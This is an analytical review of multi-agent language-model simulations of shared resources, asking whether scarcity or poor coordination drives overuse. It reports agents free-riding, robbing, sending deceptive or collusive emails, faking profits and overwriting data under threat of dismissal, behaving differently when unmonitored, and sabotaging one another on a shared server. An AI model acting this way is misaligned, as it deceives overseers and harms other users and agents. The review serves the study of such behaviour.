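Researchers often cite an older simulation, *Artificial Leviathan* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2024), as a case of cooperation emerging under pressure. Nine GPT-3.5 Turbo agents start with 10 units of land and 2 units of food each. Every agent eats one unit of food a day and can farm, rob, trade or donate. The victim of a robbery can resist or concede. A victim that concedes permanently becomes the robber's subordinate and expects protection from others in return.

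In the baseline runs, all nine agents eventually submitted to a single ruler. Across 85 runs, robbery fell from 39 percent of actions before they submitted to 4 percent afterwards, while trade rose from 13 to 23 percent. Dai and colleagues explain this with the philosopher Thomas Hobbes's argument that people accept an absolute ruler to escape constant conflict. Memory seems to help, because agents have to remember losing fights to see the advantage of conceding. When agents could remember only one day, they took more than 90 days on average to submit, compared with 21 in one baseline run.

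Dai and colleagues' farming rule implies that food is not scarce at the start, although they call the starting conditions scarce. A day's harvest is the amount of land multiplied by a random number between 0 and 1, so 10 units of land yield 5 units of food on average, five times what an agent eats (a demand-to-yield ratio of 0.2). The prompt is a better explanation for the early robberies than scarcity. It describes the agents as self-centred, frees them from ethical considerations and states that anyone with less than one unit of food has to rob to survive.

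The researchers varied memory, personality and the number of agents, but never food or land, so the simulation can't show how scarcity affects cooperation. The rules also partly explain the later peace. Resisted robberies fell from 31 to 1 percent of actions, but subordinates aren't allowed to resist their superior, and robbing a subordinate brings no status.

### Evolutionary models

Mathematical models of evolution suggest a different reason why scarcity might favour cooperation. *Scarcity may promote cooperation in populations of simple agents* (Requejo, 2013) describes populations in which limited resources allow cooperators to coexist with defectors, or dominate them, in what would otherwise be a prisoner's dilemma. The result depends on the role resources play in the model. In earlier versions, where resources limited only reproduction and deaths occurred at a constant rate, a smaller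 supply shrank the population without changing its mix of cooperators and defectors.

In *Evolutionary game theory and the tower of Babel of cooperation* (2013), a sudden drop in resources helped cooperators slightly until the population adjusted, while a sudden increase helped defectors. *Assortative clustering in a one-dimensional population with replication strategies* (2021) places individuals along a line, where cooperators can end up next to each other. A harsher environment sometimes led to a larger population because it evolved to be more cooperative. The researchers expect this effect to disappear if anyone can meet anyone.

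In these models, cooperators become more common because they leave more descendants, not because individuals decide to cooperate when food is short. This mechanism can't explain the trades in the Survival Arena's main series or the donations in the Energy Society, where agents don't reproduce. It could play a part in TerraLingua, where offspring inherit their parents' personality traits with small changes.

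### A test that could settle it

A decisive test would need demand-to-yield ratios from about 0.5, where resources are abundant, to at least 2. Most levels should lie between 0.8 and 1.5, where a group passes from having enough, through a shortage it can avoid, to one it can't. The lake calculation suggests that restraint should break down around where a fair share no longer keeps an agent alive, so cooperation would probably peak just before then. The energy study by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues covers ratios from 0.8 to 1.2, but its households can't talk or trade. The Survival Arena's main series starts at 1.3.

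Only the amount of food should vary, with memory, layout and prompt held constant. A second series should slow regrowth instead of reducing the supply, because the two changes give agents different incentives.

Researchers should also measure acts that are possible and useful at every level of scarcity, such as keeping to an agreed catch or telling the truth, and count them per living agent per turn. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* reports a link between low stocks and misaligned messages. This is evidence against the idea that scarcity improves conduct, but comparing the lowest quarter of stocks with all the rest can't show whether conduct is best at moderate scarcity. Researchers should count survival separately, because restraint can go too far. Gupta and colleagues found that altruistic groups sometimes caught too little and starved even in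 a rich lake.

Testing only one model would not be enough. In a longer simulation by Masumori and Ikegami, GPT-4.1-mini agents coordinated closely at first but stopped once they had plenty of energy, while GPT-4o agents kept up a moderate level of collective behaviour. The four main studies here also used old or small models, and newer ones may respond differently.

Finally, each level needs many more runs. If the variation among the five Survival Arena games at upkeep 2 with the full set of food sources is typical, reliably detecting a difference as large as that between 12 and 29 trades would take about a dozen games per level.

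## The view that resources collapse through poor coordination, not exploitation

A group can ruin a resource that all its members want to keep. The agents may miscalculate, expect the others to grab and so grab first, or all make the same choice when they needed to make different ones. On this view, most overfished lakes and overloaded servers are accidents of this kind.

If poor coordination causes collapse, groups should collapse even when resources are plentiful, and telling agents what they have got wrong should help. Scarcity would matter mainly because a smaller resource leaves less time to notice a mistake. If five fishermen each take one tonne more than a fair share every month, they empty a 100-tonne lake in the fourth month and a 56-tonne lake in the third.

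### Collapse in a full lake

The first GovSim results, from 2024, fit both predictions. Piatti and colleagues started every run with a full resource, and no agent needed any of it to survive. Eight of the 13 models in their main results still never made a resource last twelve months, and usually used it up in the first month or two. Even the best, GPT-4o, succeeded in only 53 percent of runs. Claude 3 Opus succeeded in 47 percent and GPT-4-turbo in 40 percent. These models are now old, but scarcity can't explain their failures.

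To find out what went wrong, the researchers tested each model on four skills, with 150 problems for each. They compared the scores with how long the model's groups had lasted, using R², which is 1 when one quantity predicts the other perfectly. The R² was 0.69 for understanding the rules of the simulation. For working out the sustainable limit, it was 0.76 when the problem stated that everyone harvests equally and 0.82 when the model had to form its own belief about the others. It was highest, at 0.92, for choosing a sustainable catch when acting alone, which no model did more than 30 percent of the time.

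Piatti and colleagues conclude that most models couldn't work through the long-term effects of their catches on the group. The correlations don't establish this, since stronger models tend to be better at most things. The skill test with the highest R² is also nearly the same task as the game, so greedy and confused models would both fail it.

An experiment with the prompt is better evidence. The researchers told each agent, in one sentence added to its memory, that the resource would shrink the next month if everyone took more than a certain amount. The idea comes from moral philosophy, where asking "what if everybody did that?" is a test of whether an act is permissible. Among groups that had not already lasted the full twelve months, the added sentence extended survival by four months on average.

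However, the sentence also states the limit, which the program has already calculated, so it could work either by making agents think about the group or by giving them the result of the calculation. *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse* (Van Erven, Zafeirakis and colleagues, 2025) tested versions of the prompt at several levels of abstraction. Older models benefited most from explicit limits, while newer ones coped better when the limits were only implied. This suggests that the prompt helped older models mainly by giving them the number.

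### Twenty tonnes each

Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, repeated the fishery test with some of the original models and several newer ones, using three to five runs per model. They also wrote a new scenario with the same mathematical structure, in which agents share a house and have to spend time removing the trash that builds up. The table shows how many months out of twelve the groups lasted on average.

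| Model | Fishery | Fishery with the added sentence | Trash |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 12.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| GPT-4o | 12.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 2.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.0 | 7.7 | 12.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.0 | 6.7 | 8.0 |
| Llama 2 13B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 12.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 11.0 |
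| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 1.3 | 2.3 | 0.0 |

GPT-4o-mini's groups emptied the lake in the first month of every run, with each agent taking exactly 20 tonnes. The agents coordinated perfectly and fairly, dividing the lake into five equal shares, but they treated it as a fixed stock and left no fish to breed. With the added sentence, each agent took exactly 10 tonnes every month and the group earned the maximum possible. Greed is an unlikely explanation for the collapse, because the agents halved their catch as soon as they had the right number.

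GPT-4o erred in the other direction. Its agents kept the fish stock alive for all twelve months but caught only 59 percent of what the lake could have yielded. They must have fished too little, or let the stock fall early and never let it recover. Agents bent on exploitation would not have given up so much of the possible catch. With the added sentence, GPT-4o's agents caught 97 percent.

The trash results are hard to explain by arithmetic alone. Only three of the eleven models sustained the fishery in every run without help, but eight sustained the house, although the arithmetic was the same. Curvo and colleagues suggest that agents work harder to avoid losses than to make gains, and note that some groups discussed taking turns, as people do with chores. A simpler explanation is that a model that tends to name large numbers could deplete the lake and still keep the house clean.

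Van Erven and colleagues also report that models trained to reason did better in GovSim than general-purpose models of similar size. One would expect this if poor planning caused the failures. But in the energy study by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, more reasoning effort substantially helped only one model in three.

### One agent out of step

Curvo and colleagues also mixed models in the same fishery. A fishery with four DeepSeek-V3 agents and one GPT-4o-mini agent lasted all twelve months. The GPT-4o-mini agent overfished at first, then cut its catch when the others objected. With two GPT-4o-mini agents, only one run in three survived, and with three, every run collapsed almost immediately. The agents can't talk until after the first catch, so by the time any of them could object, too few fish were left.

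In one of these conversations, a GPT-4o-mini agent said it had taken 20 tonnes "because I thought it might help me get ahead". This sounds more exploitative than simply dividing up a shared resource, but the agent was answering a complaint, and a language model asked to justify a number may give a plausible motive that played no part in choosing it.

Four GPT-4-turbo agents fared worse than the DeepSeek agents when one GPT-4o-mini joined them. On their own, GPT-4-turbo agents fished perfectly, at 10 tonnes each. In the mixed group, the lake collapsed after 3.7 months on average. This can be explained without greed. Suppose the newcomer takes 20 tonnes in the first month and everyone takes 10 from then on. The stock falls from 100 tonnes to 80, then 60, then 20, and the lake is empty in the fourth month after a total catch of 180 tonnes. The actual groups caught about 160. The agents may have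 agreed on a catch that was right for a full lake and kept to it as the stock fell.

Piatti and colleagues tested how a community responds to a selfish agent. Four GPT-4o agents managed a shared resource for three months before a fifth joined, with instructions to maximise its own profit and be indifferent to the others' welfare. The share of runs that lasted twelve months fell from 53 to 33 percent, and the average gain per agent fell from 66 units to 35. In one successful run, the newcomer took a large catch in its first month, then reduced it after discussions with the others. Exploitation can ruin a resource, but the newcomer in this experiment was selfish because the researchers had instructed it to be.

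### When agents think alike

Identical agents can coordinate fairly easily at the lake because the right choice is the same for all five. If one copy works out that it should take 10 tonnes, the others probably will too. Sharing a limited number of parking spaces or charging points is harder because some agents have to go and others have to stay away, and agents that reason alike are likely to make the same choice.

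Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, call this problem the symmetry trap. In one of their tests, two agents have to collect eight balls, and if both reach for the same ball, neither gets it. Because the agents are copies with the same information, they choose from the same probability distribution. The best they can do is pick at random, which gives them a 7/8 chance of reaching for different balls. With six balls left the chance is 5/6, then 3/4, then 1/2, so the chance of finishing in four steps without a collision is at most 27 percent. When the researchers removed all randomness from the models' output, the agents never finished, because after each collision both revised their choice in the same way and collided again.

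Predicting what the others will do may not help agents coordinate. In this test, their predictions were right only about 30 percent of the time. When an agent predicts what its copy will do, it repeats its own reasoning, and both then respond to the same prediction.

Yuan and colleagues propose that agents look at the task instead. Each agent has a public label, such as A0 to A4. Before acting, it decides whether the labels already determine who does what, and whether the task requires everyone to act together, divide something up or take turns. It then works out a division for the whole group and takes its own part. If all the agents read the situation the same way, they arrive at the same plan without communicating.

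The researchers tried this in GovSim with five copies of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a 2026 model, and no communication between them. For each scenario, the table shows the percentage of the twelve rounds that the resource lasted, averaged over 50 games.

| Method | Fishery | Pasture | Pollution | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary step-by-step reasoning | 46.5 | 21.3 | 11.7 | 26.5 |
| Predicting the others, then responding | 63.3 | 19.5 | 13.7 | 32.2 |
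| Reading the task and dividing it | 99.0 | 72.0 | 84.5 | 85.2 |

Yuan and colleagues argue that predicting other agents' behaviour fails because an agent that expects others to harvest has "a reason to harvest first". The results only partly support this, since one of the three prediction methods they tested did worse than ordinary reasoning but the other two did better.

A further test supports their argument more strongly. It checked whether the new method's instructions alone could preserve the resource. These instructions tell agents that whatever one takes is lost to the rest and that they should divide the resource into shares. When the researchers added them to the predict-and-respond method, the resource lasted only 39.1 percent of the time. The agents still based their final choice on what they expected the others to take.

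Without the new method's step in which agents consider who owns what, the agents repeated GPT-4o-mini's mistake of dividing up the whole resource rather than just the amount it could replace, and survival fell to 58.1 percent.

### Seven small models and a few places

In Johnson's experiment, with seven agents and one to six places, agents do need to make different choices. The models are tiny by current standards, with 124 to 410 million parameters. They have no information about how many places or agents there are, and their input doesn't describe a resource.

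In each round, the model receives a string of digits, such as "3,1,2,4,", giving the number of agents that tried for a place in recent rounds. It predicts the next digit, as language models do with any text. The program then adds up the model's probabilities for the digits from 0 to C, where C is the number of places. The sum, q, is the model's implied probability that there will be room.

Each agent also has a disposition p between 0 and 1, and tries for a place with probability

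p × q + (1 − p) × (1 − q).

If q is 0.7, an agent with p = 1 follows the forecast and goes 70 percent of the time, while an agent with p = 0 does the opposite and goes 30 percent of the time. An agent gains a point if it goes when there is room or stays away when there isn't, and loses a point otherwise. In the versions with learning, p changes in response to the agent's results.

Johnson compared five kinds of group. In the simplest, every agent flips a coin weighted so that the expected number of attempts equals the number of places. The others add learning, a mixture of models, or both. The most elaborate also has code that sorts agents with similar dispositions into what Johnson calls tribes. Johnson calculated the results for the coin flips and for identical models with learning. He ran the three kinds of group with mixed models 20 times at each number of places, for 500 rounds each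 time.

The best-performing group depended on C/N, the number of places divided by the number of agents. Below about 0.5, learning and diversity made overload more common than it was with coin flips. Above 0.5, they made it rarer, and the groups that combined them hardly ever overloaded the system when there were plenty of places. The effect reversed at about the same ratio with 11 and 15 agents.

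Much of the effect of scarcity is mechanical, because similar demand meets a smaller capacity. Seven agents usually split into two opposing tribes of three and one agent on its own. When three agents try for a place at the same time, they overload a system with two places but fit easily into one with four. Johnson found that about three or four agents tried for a place even when there was room for more.

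With a single place, the most elaborate groups overloaded the system in 91.5 percent of rounds, whereas weighted coin flips would do so in only 26 percent. The agents that followed their forecasts still scored a point in 84.2 percent of rounds. An agent can score in an overloaded round only by staying away, so these agents must have scored by holding back in at least three quarters of all rounds. Johnson describes some individuals as profiting while the group fails, but holding back is not exploitation in any ordinary sense.

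These agents forecast digits and have no motive to exploit anyone. They don't know that a resource exists, and they score no more for taking a place than for correctly leaving it alone. The experiment shows that a system can overload badly without greed, but not how often greed is the cause when agents do understand their situation.

### A crowded bar and a busy server

In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) gave larger models a similar game and explained the rules. Each round, three or four agents decide whether to go to a bar with one or two places, knowing its capacity and the number of players. With four agents and two places, groups of larger models such as GPT-4-turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5 overcrowded the bar in 72.5 percent of rounds. Smaller models overcrowded it in 53.8 percent, and deciding by coin flip would overcrowd it in 31.25 percent.

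The finding that larger models do worse is shaky because the runs also differed in the agents' prompted personalities and in how the researchers added randomness. It is also hard to reconcile with another of their results. When they grouped agents by behaviour, 19 of the 20 agents in one set of four-agent runs with large models fell into a cluster whose members attended an overcrowded bar in only 21 percent of rounds on average.

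Personality mattered more than size. With three agents and one place at the bar, groups told to be cautious overcrowded it in 25 percent of rounds, about as often as weighted coin flips would. Groups told to follow trends overcrowded it in 81 percent of rounds, and optimistic groups in 89 percent.

Mori and Johnson blame similar reasoning, which leads agents to move together. But the optimists seem to have failed simply because each of them went to the bar too often. Three agents that each go four times out of five will overcrowd the bar 90 percent of the time, even if they choose independently. Mori and Johnson's own measure showed little correlation between the agents' choices from round to round.

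The agents didn't gain by going so often. If the other two each go four times out of five, an agent wins 4 percent of the time by going and 64 percent of the time by staying at home. A selfish agent that understood this would have stayed at home more.

*Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes five service agents that share a server with 20 teraflops of computing capacity (20 trillion calculations per second) and ask for more than it can supply. The researchers classify this as a structural problem, in which local choices inadvertently overload the system, distinct from what they call incentive exploitation.

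That classification doesn't explain why the agents asked for so much. A service might overestimate its workload, or pad its request because it expects to receive only part of what it asks for. Comparing each request with the computing power the job needed would help distinguish these two explanations.

In a scheduling task from the same study, agents again compete for scarce computing power, but this time they can gain at others' expense. Cheap computing time is limited, and agents can pay a fee to reorder the queue. Some pairs of agents repeatedly moved each other forward, which delayed everyone else. Warnings and instructions to behave fairly often did not stop exploitative behaviour when it was still profitable.

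### Agents that understand and still free-ride

*Corrupted by Reasoning* is the best-known evidence against the view that coordination is the whole problem, which implies that agents that reason well should cooperate well. In its public goods game, seven agents receive 20 tokens each and decide how many to put into a common pot. The program multiplies the pot by 1.6 and divides it equally among them. Each token in the pot therefore creates 1.6 tokens for the group but returns only 0.23 to the agent that gave it. The prompts include no goal, and the agents can't talk to each other.

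Over 15 rounds, Llama 3.3 70B contributed 18.7 tokens on average and GPT-4o 13.7. The reasoning model o1-mini contributed 5.4, and gave 5 tokens or fewer in 69 percent of its decisions. In one round it wrote that the others had been giving about 10 tokens and that "contributing 0 tokens allows me to maximize my own payoff". This is a plan to benefit from the contributions it expected from the others, not a misreading of the rules or a defence against greedy partners.

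The evidence against reasoning models in general is weaker. At its low and medium reasoning settings, o3-mini gave a fairly steady 9 to 11 tokens and rarely or never free-rode. At the high setting it gave more on average but free-rode in 30 percent of decisions, though that figure comes from a single run. All these models date from early 2025 or earlier.

Free-riding also left o1-mini worse off. Its groups averaged 39.8 tokens per agent per round, compared with 48.1 for GPT-4o. It responded to the incentive within a round but failed to account for what would happen when six copies of itself did the same, so its behaviour was both exploitative and short-sighted. Reasoning could help in GovSim and do harm here because a patient, selfish fisherman has good reason to preserve the lake, while the selfish choice in any single round of the public goods game is to give nothing.

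*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) separated strategy from arithmetic in a different way. The researchers asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to describe a strategy in words and then turn it into a program, which played the game without further help from the model. Half the prompts asked for a strategy that served the group and half for a selfish one. The researchers collected 9,216 programs and tested them in groups of up to 256 players over 20 rounds.

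One of their three games involves a common-pool resource. With n players and a stock of S, a restrained player takes S/(2n) and an intensive player takes twice as much. If everyone shows restraint, half the stock remains and it grows back to its full size. If everyone harvests intensively, the stock disappears in one round and never returns. A stock that is already low recovers only if at least two thirds of the players show restraint.

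Some results support the coordination view. In groups of 64, Gemini's strategies achieved only about half the possible welfare even when all of them came from prompts to serve the group, because the programs weren't restrained enough. Claude's and GPT's strategies from such prompts did well at every group size.

Selection among strategies changes the results. Willis and colleagues simulated 512 users who could see how well others' assistants were doing and copy the model and attitude of a more successful user. Even with the largest possible difference in payoffs, a user copied the better setup only 73 percent of the time. The table shows the outcome after 2,000 generations.

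| Game | Group size | Users with a group-minded setup (%) | Welfare (% of possible range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common-pool resource | 4 | 56 | 91 |
| Common-pool resource | 64 | 19 | 15 |
| Public goods | 4 | 40 | 65 |
| Public goods | 64 | 11 | 4 |
| Avoiding a shared disaster | 4 | 18 | 57 |
| Avoiding a shared disaster | 64 | 9 | 23 |

Large groups did badly because each player bears little of the damage it causes. If one player in a fully restrained group of four switches to intensive harvesting, it doubles its catch and reduces what is left to regrow by a quarter. In a group of 64, the same switch also doubles its catch but reduces what is left by less than 2 percent. Selfish setups therefore look successful, and other users copy them.

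In this simulation, the population drifts towards selfish strategies because users keep the assistants that work for them, even if no agent decides to become more exploitative. Better arithmetic by the agents wouldn't prevent this. However, the simulation leaves out communication, reputation and any reason for choosing an assistant other than its payoff, and the selfish strategies exist only because users asked for them.

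### Telling misjudgement from exploitation

A falling stock looks the same whatever the cause, so to identify the cause, researchers need to change a condition that affects one kind of agent but not another. It helps to distinguish agents that miscalculate from those that can calculate correctly but distrust the others. The table shows what each kind of agent should do in the lake.

| Change to the test | Agent that miscalculates | Agent that distrusts the others | Agent that exploits |
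|---|---|---|---|
| State the sustainable catch per agent | Takes its share | Still takes too much | Still takes too much |
| Guarantee that the others will take only their shares | Still takes too much | Takes its share | Still takes too much |
| Hide this agent's catch from the others | Does not change | Does not change | Takes more |

GPT-4o-mini's response to the added sentence in GovSim matches the first column. The Qwen agents that received advice to share but acted on predictions about the others look more like the second. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's behaviour in the study by Backmann and colleagues fits the third column, since it almost always violated users' privacy when it faced bankruptcy, even against an opponent that always cooperated. o1-mini's plan to live off the others' contributions also fits the third.

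Researchers could also ask agents to forecast the others' catches and next month's stock before each catch. If an agent correctly predicts that the others will hold back and that the stock will collapse, but overfishes anyway, mistaken forecasts do not explain its overfishing. The forecasts should come from the same run as the catches, since a model may do a calculation correctly in a separate test but fail to apply it in the game. Asking for forecasts may change the agents' behaviour, so some groups should play without being asked.

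The direction of agents' errors also helps distinguish miscalculation from exploitation, because exploitation only leads agents to take too much, while miscalculation should sometimes lead them to take too little. GPT-4o may have taken too little in the fishery, as did many of the agents playing for survival in the study by Downes and colleagues.

*MASTOC-LLM* (Tuoti, 2026) gives a reason to expect a mixture of causes. In its simulation, three agents decide each round whether to add a cow to a shared pasture, remove one or leave the herd unchanged. Preliminary runs with Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini and a version of DeepSeek-R1 produced four recurring kinds of collapse. Tuoti calls one of them "Defection Cascade" and another "Overshoot-Panic", but doesn't report how often each occurred.

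Researchers would have to run the tests in the table at several demand-to-yield ratios to find out what scarcity contributes. If telling agents the sustainable catch restores their restraint at every ratio, they were miscalculating, and scarcity only made their mistakes more damaging. If agents that know the limit and can rely on the others to keep to it start to overfish only when the resource is scarce, scarcity has given them a reason to exploit.

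## What the experiments show about deployed agents

Agents at work share computing time, request limits, stock and money. Running short of these is often quite unlike running short of fish.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes an everyday case. An organisation gives a team of agents a fixed pool of credits for an online service, and the pool refills once a day. No agent has an incentive to save credits, so the team runs out well before the refill. Work then stalls for every agent, including those that used the service modestly.

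Suppose five agents draw at a steady pace on a pool of 1,000 credits. Over a full day, four would use 300 each and the fifth only 150. The pool runs out about three quarters of the way through the day, when the fifth agent has had 111 of the 150 credits it needed. The next morning the pool is full again, whatever the agents did. In the lake, restraint makes later catches larger because the fish left in the water breed. Leftover credits produce nothing, so these agents need a fair way to divide each day's supply more than a plan to preserve it.

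Reid and colleagues' credits example is hypothetical, and the main experiment they cite for this kind of failure is GovSim. GovSim's lake is a better model for another of their examples, in which agents manage water in a reservoir. Request limits and computing time more closely resemble Johnson's experiment, where all the places were available again in the next round. A fixed budget is more like the dwindling energy stores in Masumori and Ikegami's test.

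Even the energy study does not closely model a real battery. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues chose a reserve that regrows like a living population because it gives a clear sustainable limit. They note that a study of physical storage would also need to model outside generation, charging limits and electricity network constraints.

### The main designs

The table compares eight simulations relevant to scarcity. The agents in the last two rows had no common pool that restraint could have preserved.

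| Study | What was scarce | Avoidable? | Behaviour measured | Models | Runs per condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues | Regrowth of a shared reserve | Yes | Requests, state of the reserve | 3, from 2026 | 10 per model |
| Rehm | Size of the lake | Just, at a capacity of 65; no, at 56 | Catches, survival, laws | 8, mostly small | 5 per model |
| Mohammadi and Yavari | Starting power | Yes | Taps on a forbidden grid | 11, from 2025 or earlier | 10 per model |
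| Pasichnyk | Food, relative to need | Only at the lowest need | Trades, attacks | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1, or 2 at the lowest need |
| *TerraLingua* | Amount and spread of food | Unclear | Aggression, theft, gifts | A 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model | 5 |
| Masumori and Ikegami | Energy that never regrew | No | Attacks, sharing | 8, from 2025 or earlier | Apparently 6 per model |
| Choudhury and colleagues | Turns to finish a task | No common pool | Favours to another agent | GPT-6 Luna | 20 |
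| *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* | Each agent's own stock | No common pool | Misaligned emails | 13, in mixed groups | Not assigned; 20 runs in all |

The best-controlled tests of a shared resource, in the first two rows, used groups of only four or five agents. The most realistic setting, in the last row, did not control scarcity. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) similarly criticises economic simulations in general as small and heavily restricted, often to two-agent markets with fixed rules of interaction.

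### Threats of shutdown

In several of these simulations, agents are told that they will die or shut down if they run out of resources. A deployed agent that runs out of credits usually just waits for more. If survival language changes behaviour by itself, simulations that use it will overstate the effect of an ordinary shortage.

Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Survive at All Costs*, found serious misconduct by agents threatened with dismissal, with no shared resource involved. They had a single agent prepare a company's annual reports for five years, two profitable and three loss-making. The prompt said that consecutive losses would lead to the agent's dismissal and that its work might not be fully monitored. Four models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.1, GLM-4.5 and a Qwen3 reasoning model) each completed the five-year task five times. All their reports for the profitable years were correct.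 Of the 60 reports for the loss-making years, 31 showed a false profit, and in many of these cases the agent also overwrote the raw data.

The prompt always included the threat of shutdown, so these figures compare good years with bad ones, not threatened agents with unthreatened ones. An agent might also fake a profit because it thinks its job is to please the board. Still, no shared supply was running low. A scarcity experiment that threatens shutdown only in its harsh condition could therefore produce deception that has little to do with the resource.

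Downes and colleagues also question whether simulated survival matters to the agent at all. They argue that a number in a prompt is a real stake only if it persists across interactions and limits what the agent can do next. Simulated death partly meets this standard, because a dead agent gets no more turns in that run. Choudhury and colleagues' turn limits meet it better, since an agent with four turns really could do less work.

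Those agents faced no threat of death but still stopped doing favours when they had only four turns, while finishing 98 percent of their own tasks. Putting their own work first is reasonable for busy agents and very different from theft. With eight turns they did fewer favours than with 15, but Choudhury and colleagues measured about the same amount of harm.

### Noticing the test

An agent that suspects it is being tested may behave better because it expects to be graded, or worse because it thinks nobody real can get hurt. Wording can matter a great deal. In Masumori and Ikegami's simulation, a single sentence about a game reduced GPT-4o's attacks.

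Asking models what they would secretly do is not a reliable way to learn how they would act. Lu and colleagues gave 20 models 1,000 short scenarios in which an AI system could save itself by harming others. Each model had to write a "superficial thought" for users and an "inner thought" that nobody else would see, and make a choice in both. GPT-5-Chat chose the harmful option in 0.9 percent of its superficial thoughts and 92.7 percent of its inner ones. For Claude Opus 4.1, the figures were 1.5 and 2.9 percent, though it refused about a third of the cases. Lu and colleagues treat the inner thought as the one that guides action. But asking for both a public thought and a hidden one strongly suggests that the two should differ, so the answers may reflect the format more than what the model would do.

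A more promising method, which Reid and colleagues recommend for detecting collusion, is to vary only what agents are told about their situation. Evaluators tell some agents that they are being evaluated, others that they are in production, and others that no monitoring is active. In a scarcity experiment, they would need to do this at every resource level. If suspicion of a test makes agents take two fewer units whether the pool is full or nearly empty, the comparison between plenty and scarcity is still sound. The comparison is biased only if agents are more suspicious in one condition or react differently to suspicion there. That is quite possible, since a story about starving agents looks more like a test than one about agents with plenty.

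### Groups of copies

In most of the simulations, every agent in a group was a copy of one model, and copies tend to make the same choices. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which 30 agents built a game together. Starting at the same time, 18 of them created a branch of the code with the same name. In another experiment, over half of the agents in a group chose to build one of two kinds of program, although they could talk to each other and were free to build anything impressive.

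When copies of one model share a resource, they are likely to make the same mistake. In GovSim, for example, the five GPT-4o-mini agents each took 20 tonnes from the lake. Self-play therefore tends to produce all-or-nothing results. A group of different models might include a few agents that take too much and a few that take too little, and so run down the resource more slowly. Anthropic, whose own experiments used groups of Claude agents, expects deployed agents to vary more because they will have different backgrounds and won't all be Claude.

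Self-play may also make agents look less exploitative than they would be among strangers. In the energy study, the same copies that drained the reserve later went without. Deployed agents may work for different organisations, and then one can gain while another bears the loss. Reid and colleagues argue that voluntary restraint won't last in such a setting, because organisations whose agents hold back will lose out to those whose agents don't. A test with four identical households can't show this selection between organisations over time.

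### Vending machines low on stock

*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* avoids some of these problems. Its agents ran competing vending-machine businesses at one location for a simulated year. A run typically had four agents, often on different models. Each started with $500, paid a $2 daily fee and dropped out after missing the fee ten days in a row. Agents ordered stock from suppliers, could see their rivals' prices, and could email each other or transfer goods and money. Their instructions were to run the business profitably, and neither encouraged nor discouraged deception.

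The 20 runs produced 2,583 emails between agents. The researchers counted an email as misaligned if it contained a false factual claim, manipulation, a threat or an attempt to collude on prices. A language model judged the emails, and a program checked factual claims against the simulator's records. By this measure, 12.6 percent of emails were misaligned.

An agent whose stock was in the lowest quarter for its run had 1.58 times the odds of sending a misaligned email (95 percent confidence interval 1.09 to 2.29). If an agent would otherwise send a misaligned email 12 percent of the time, this raises the figure to about 18 percent. The estimate was weaker under judges from two other model families, and it fell to 1.10, which is not statistically significant, for emails on which all three judges agreed. But the association held when a majority of the judges decided which emails were misaligned.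 When the researchers compared each agent with itself at other times, the odds ratio was 1.51, so the association isn't just a result of badly run businesses also having dishonest agents.

Timing may partly explain the link between low stock and misaligned emails. The odds of a misaligned email fell by about 10 percent with every 30 simulated days. If agents also held less stock while they were setting up, the two would occur together even if low stock didn't cause the emails. The measure of scarcity is also relative, since it counts the lowest quarter of stock levels in each run as scarce, even if no agent ever came close to selling out.

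Many of the false statements look more like carelessness than lying. False factual claims made up about 65 percent of the misaligned emails. The main judge found no stated intent to deceive in any of the 131 emails of this type that had a summary of the agent's reasoning, although a summary can omit such intent. Agents could have used a banking tool to check all 137 of their false claims about payments. In 73 percent of these cases, the agent had read its account records within the previous simulated day. Agents short of stock may simply make more of these mistakes.

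Other agents' behaviour mattered at least as much as stock. The odds that an agent's next email to a business partner was misaligned were 1.65 times as high if the last five emails it had received included a misaligned one from that partner. The researchers found no association between falling revenue and misaligned emails, but they had only 196 emails to test this. The evidence suggests a modest link between low stock and misaligned messages in one simulated market. It doesn't show that agents take more from a shared supply when that supply runs low, because each agent had its own stock.

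### A flooded queue and a contested server

Anthropic tested a situation much closer to a shared supply by asking agents to manage queues of jobs on a system with limited bandwidth. Without any other way to coordinate, the agents quickly set up background programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run they sent 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs.

This could plausibly happen to a real service. An agent gains by asking more often if the others don't, but once they all do, none has an advantage and the system is overloaded. The agents don't have to be malicious, because an agent that is trying to finish its job and keeps getting refused has an obvious reason to try again.

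Anthropic gives figures for only one run, however, and doesn't compare the result with a system that had bandwidth to spare. The agents may have asked so often because slots were scarce. Or they may habitually check many times a second, which would go unnoticed on a system with enough capacity. The comparison matters because a fixed habit can look like a response to scarcity. In Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' experiment, for example, the Grok households' reserve fell almost exactly as it would have if every household had always requested the full amount.

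In a second experiment, agents sharing a server sabotaged each other, but not because the server was scarce. Anthropic had three copies of a model rewrite the same program on one machine, each in a different programming language, without telling them about each other. The agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They locked each other's accounts, ran scripts that repeatedly killed the others' programs and disguised malicious code as another agent's work.

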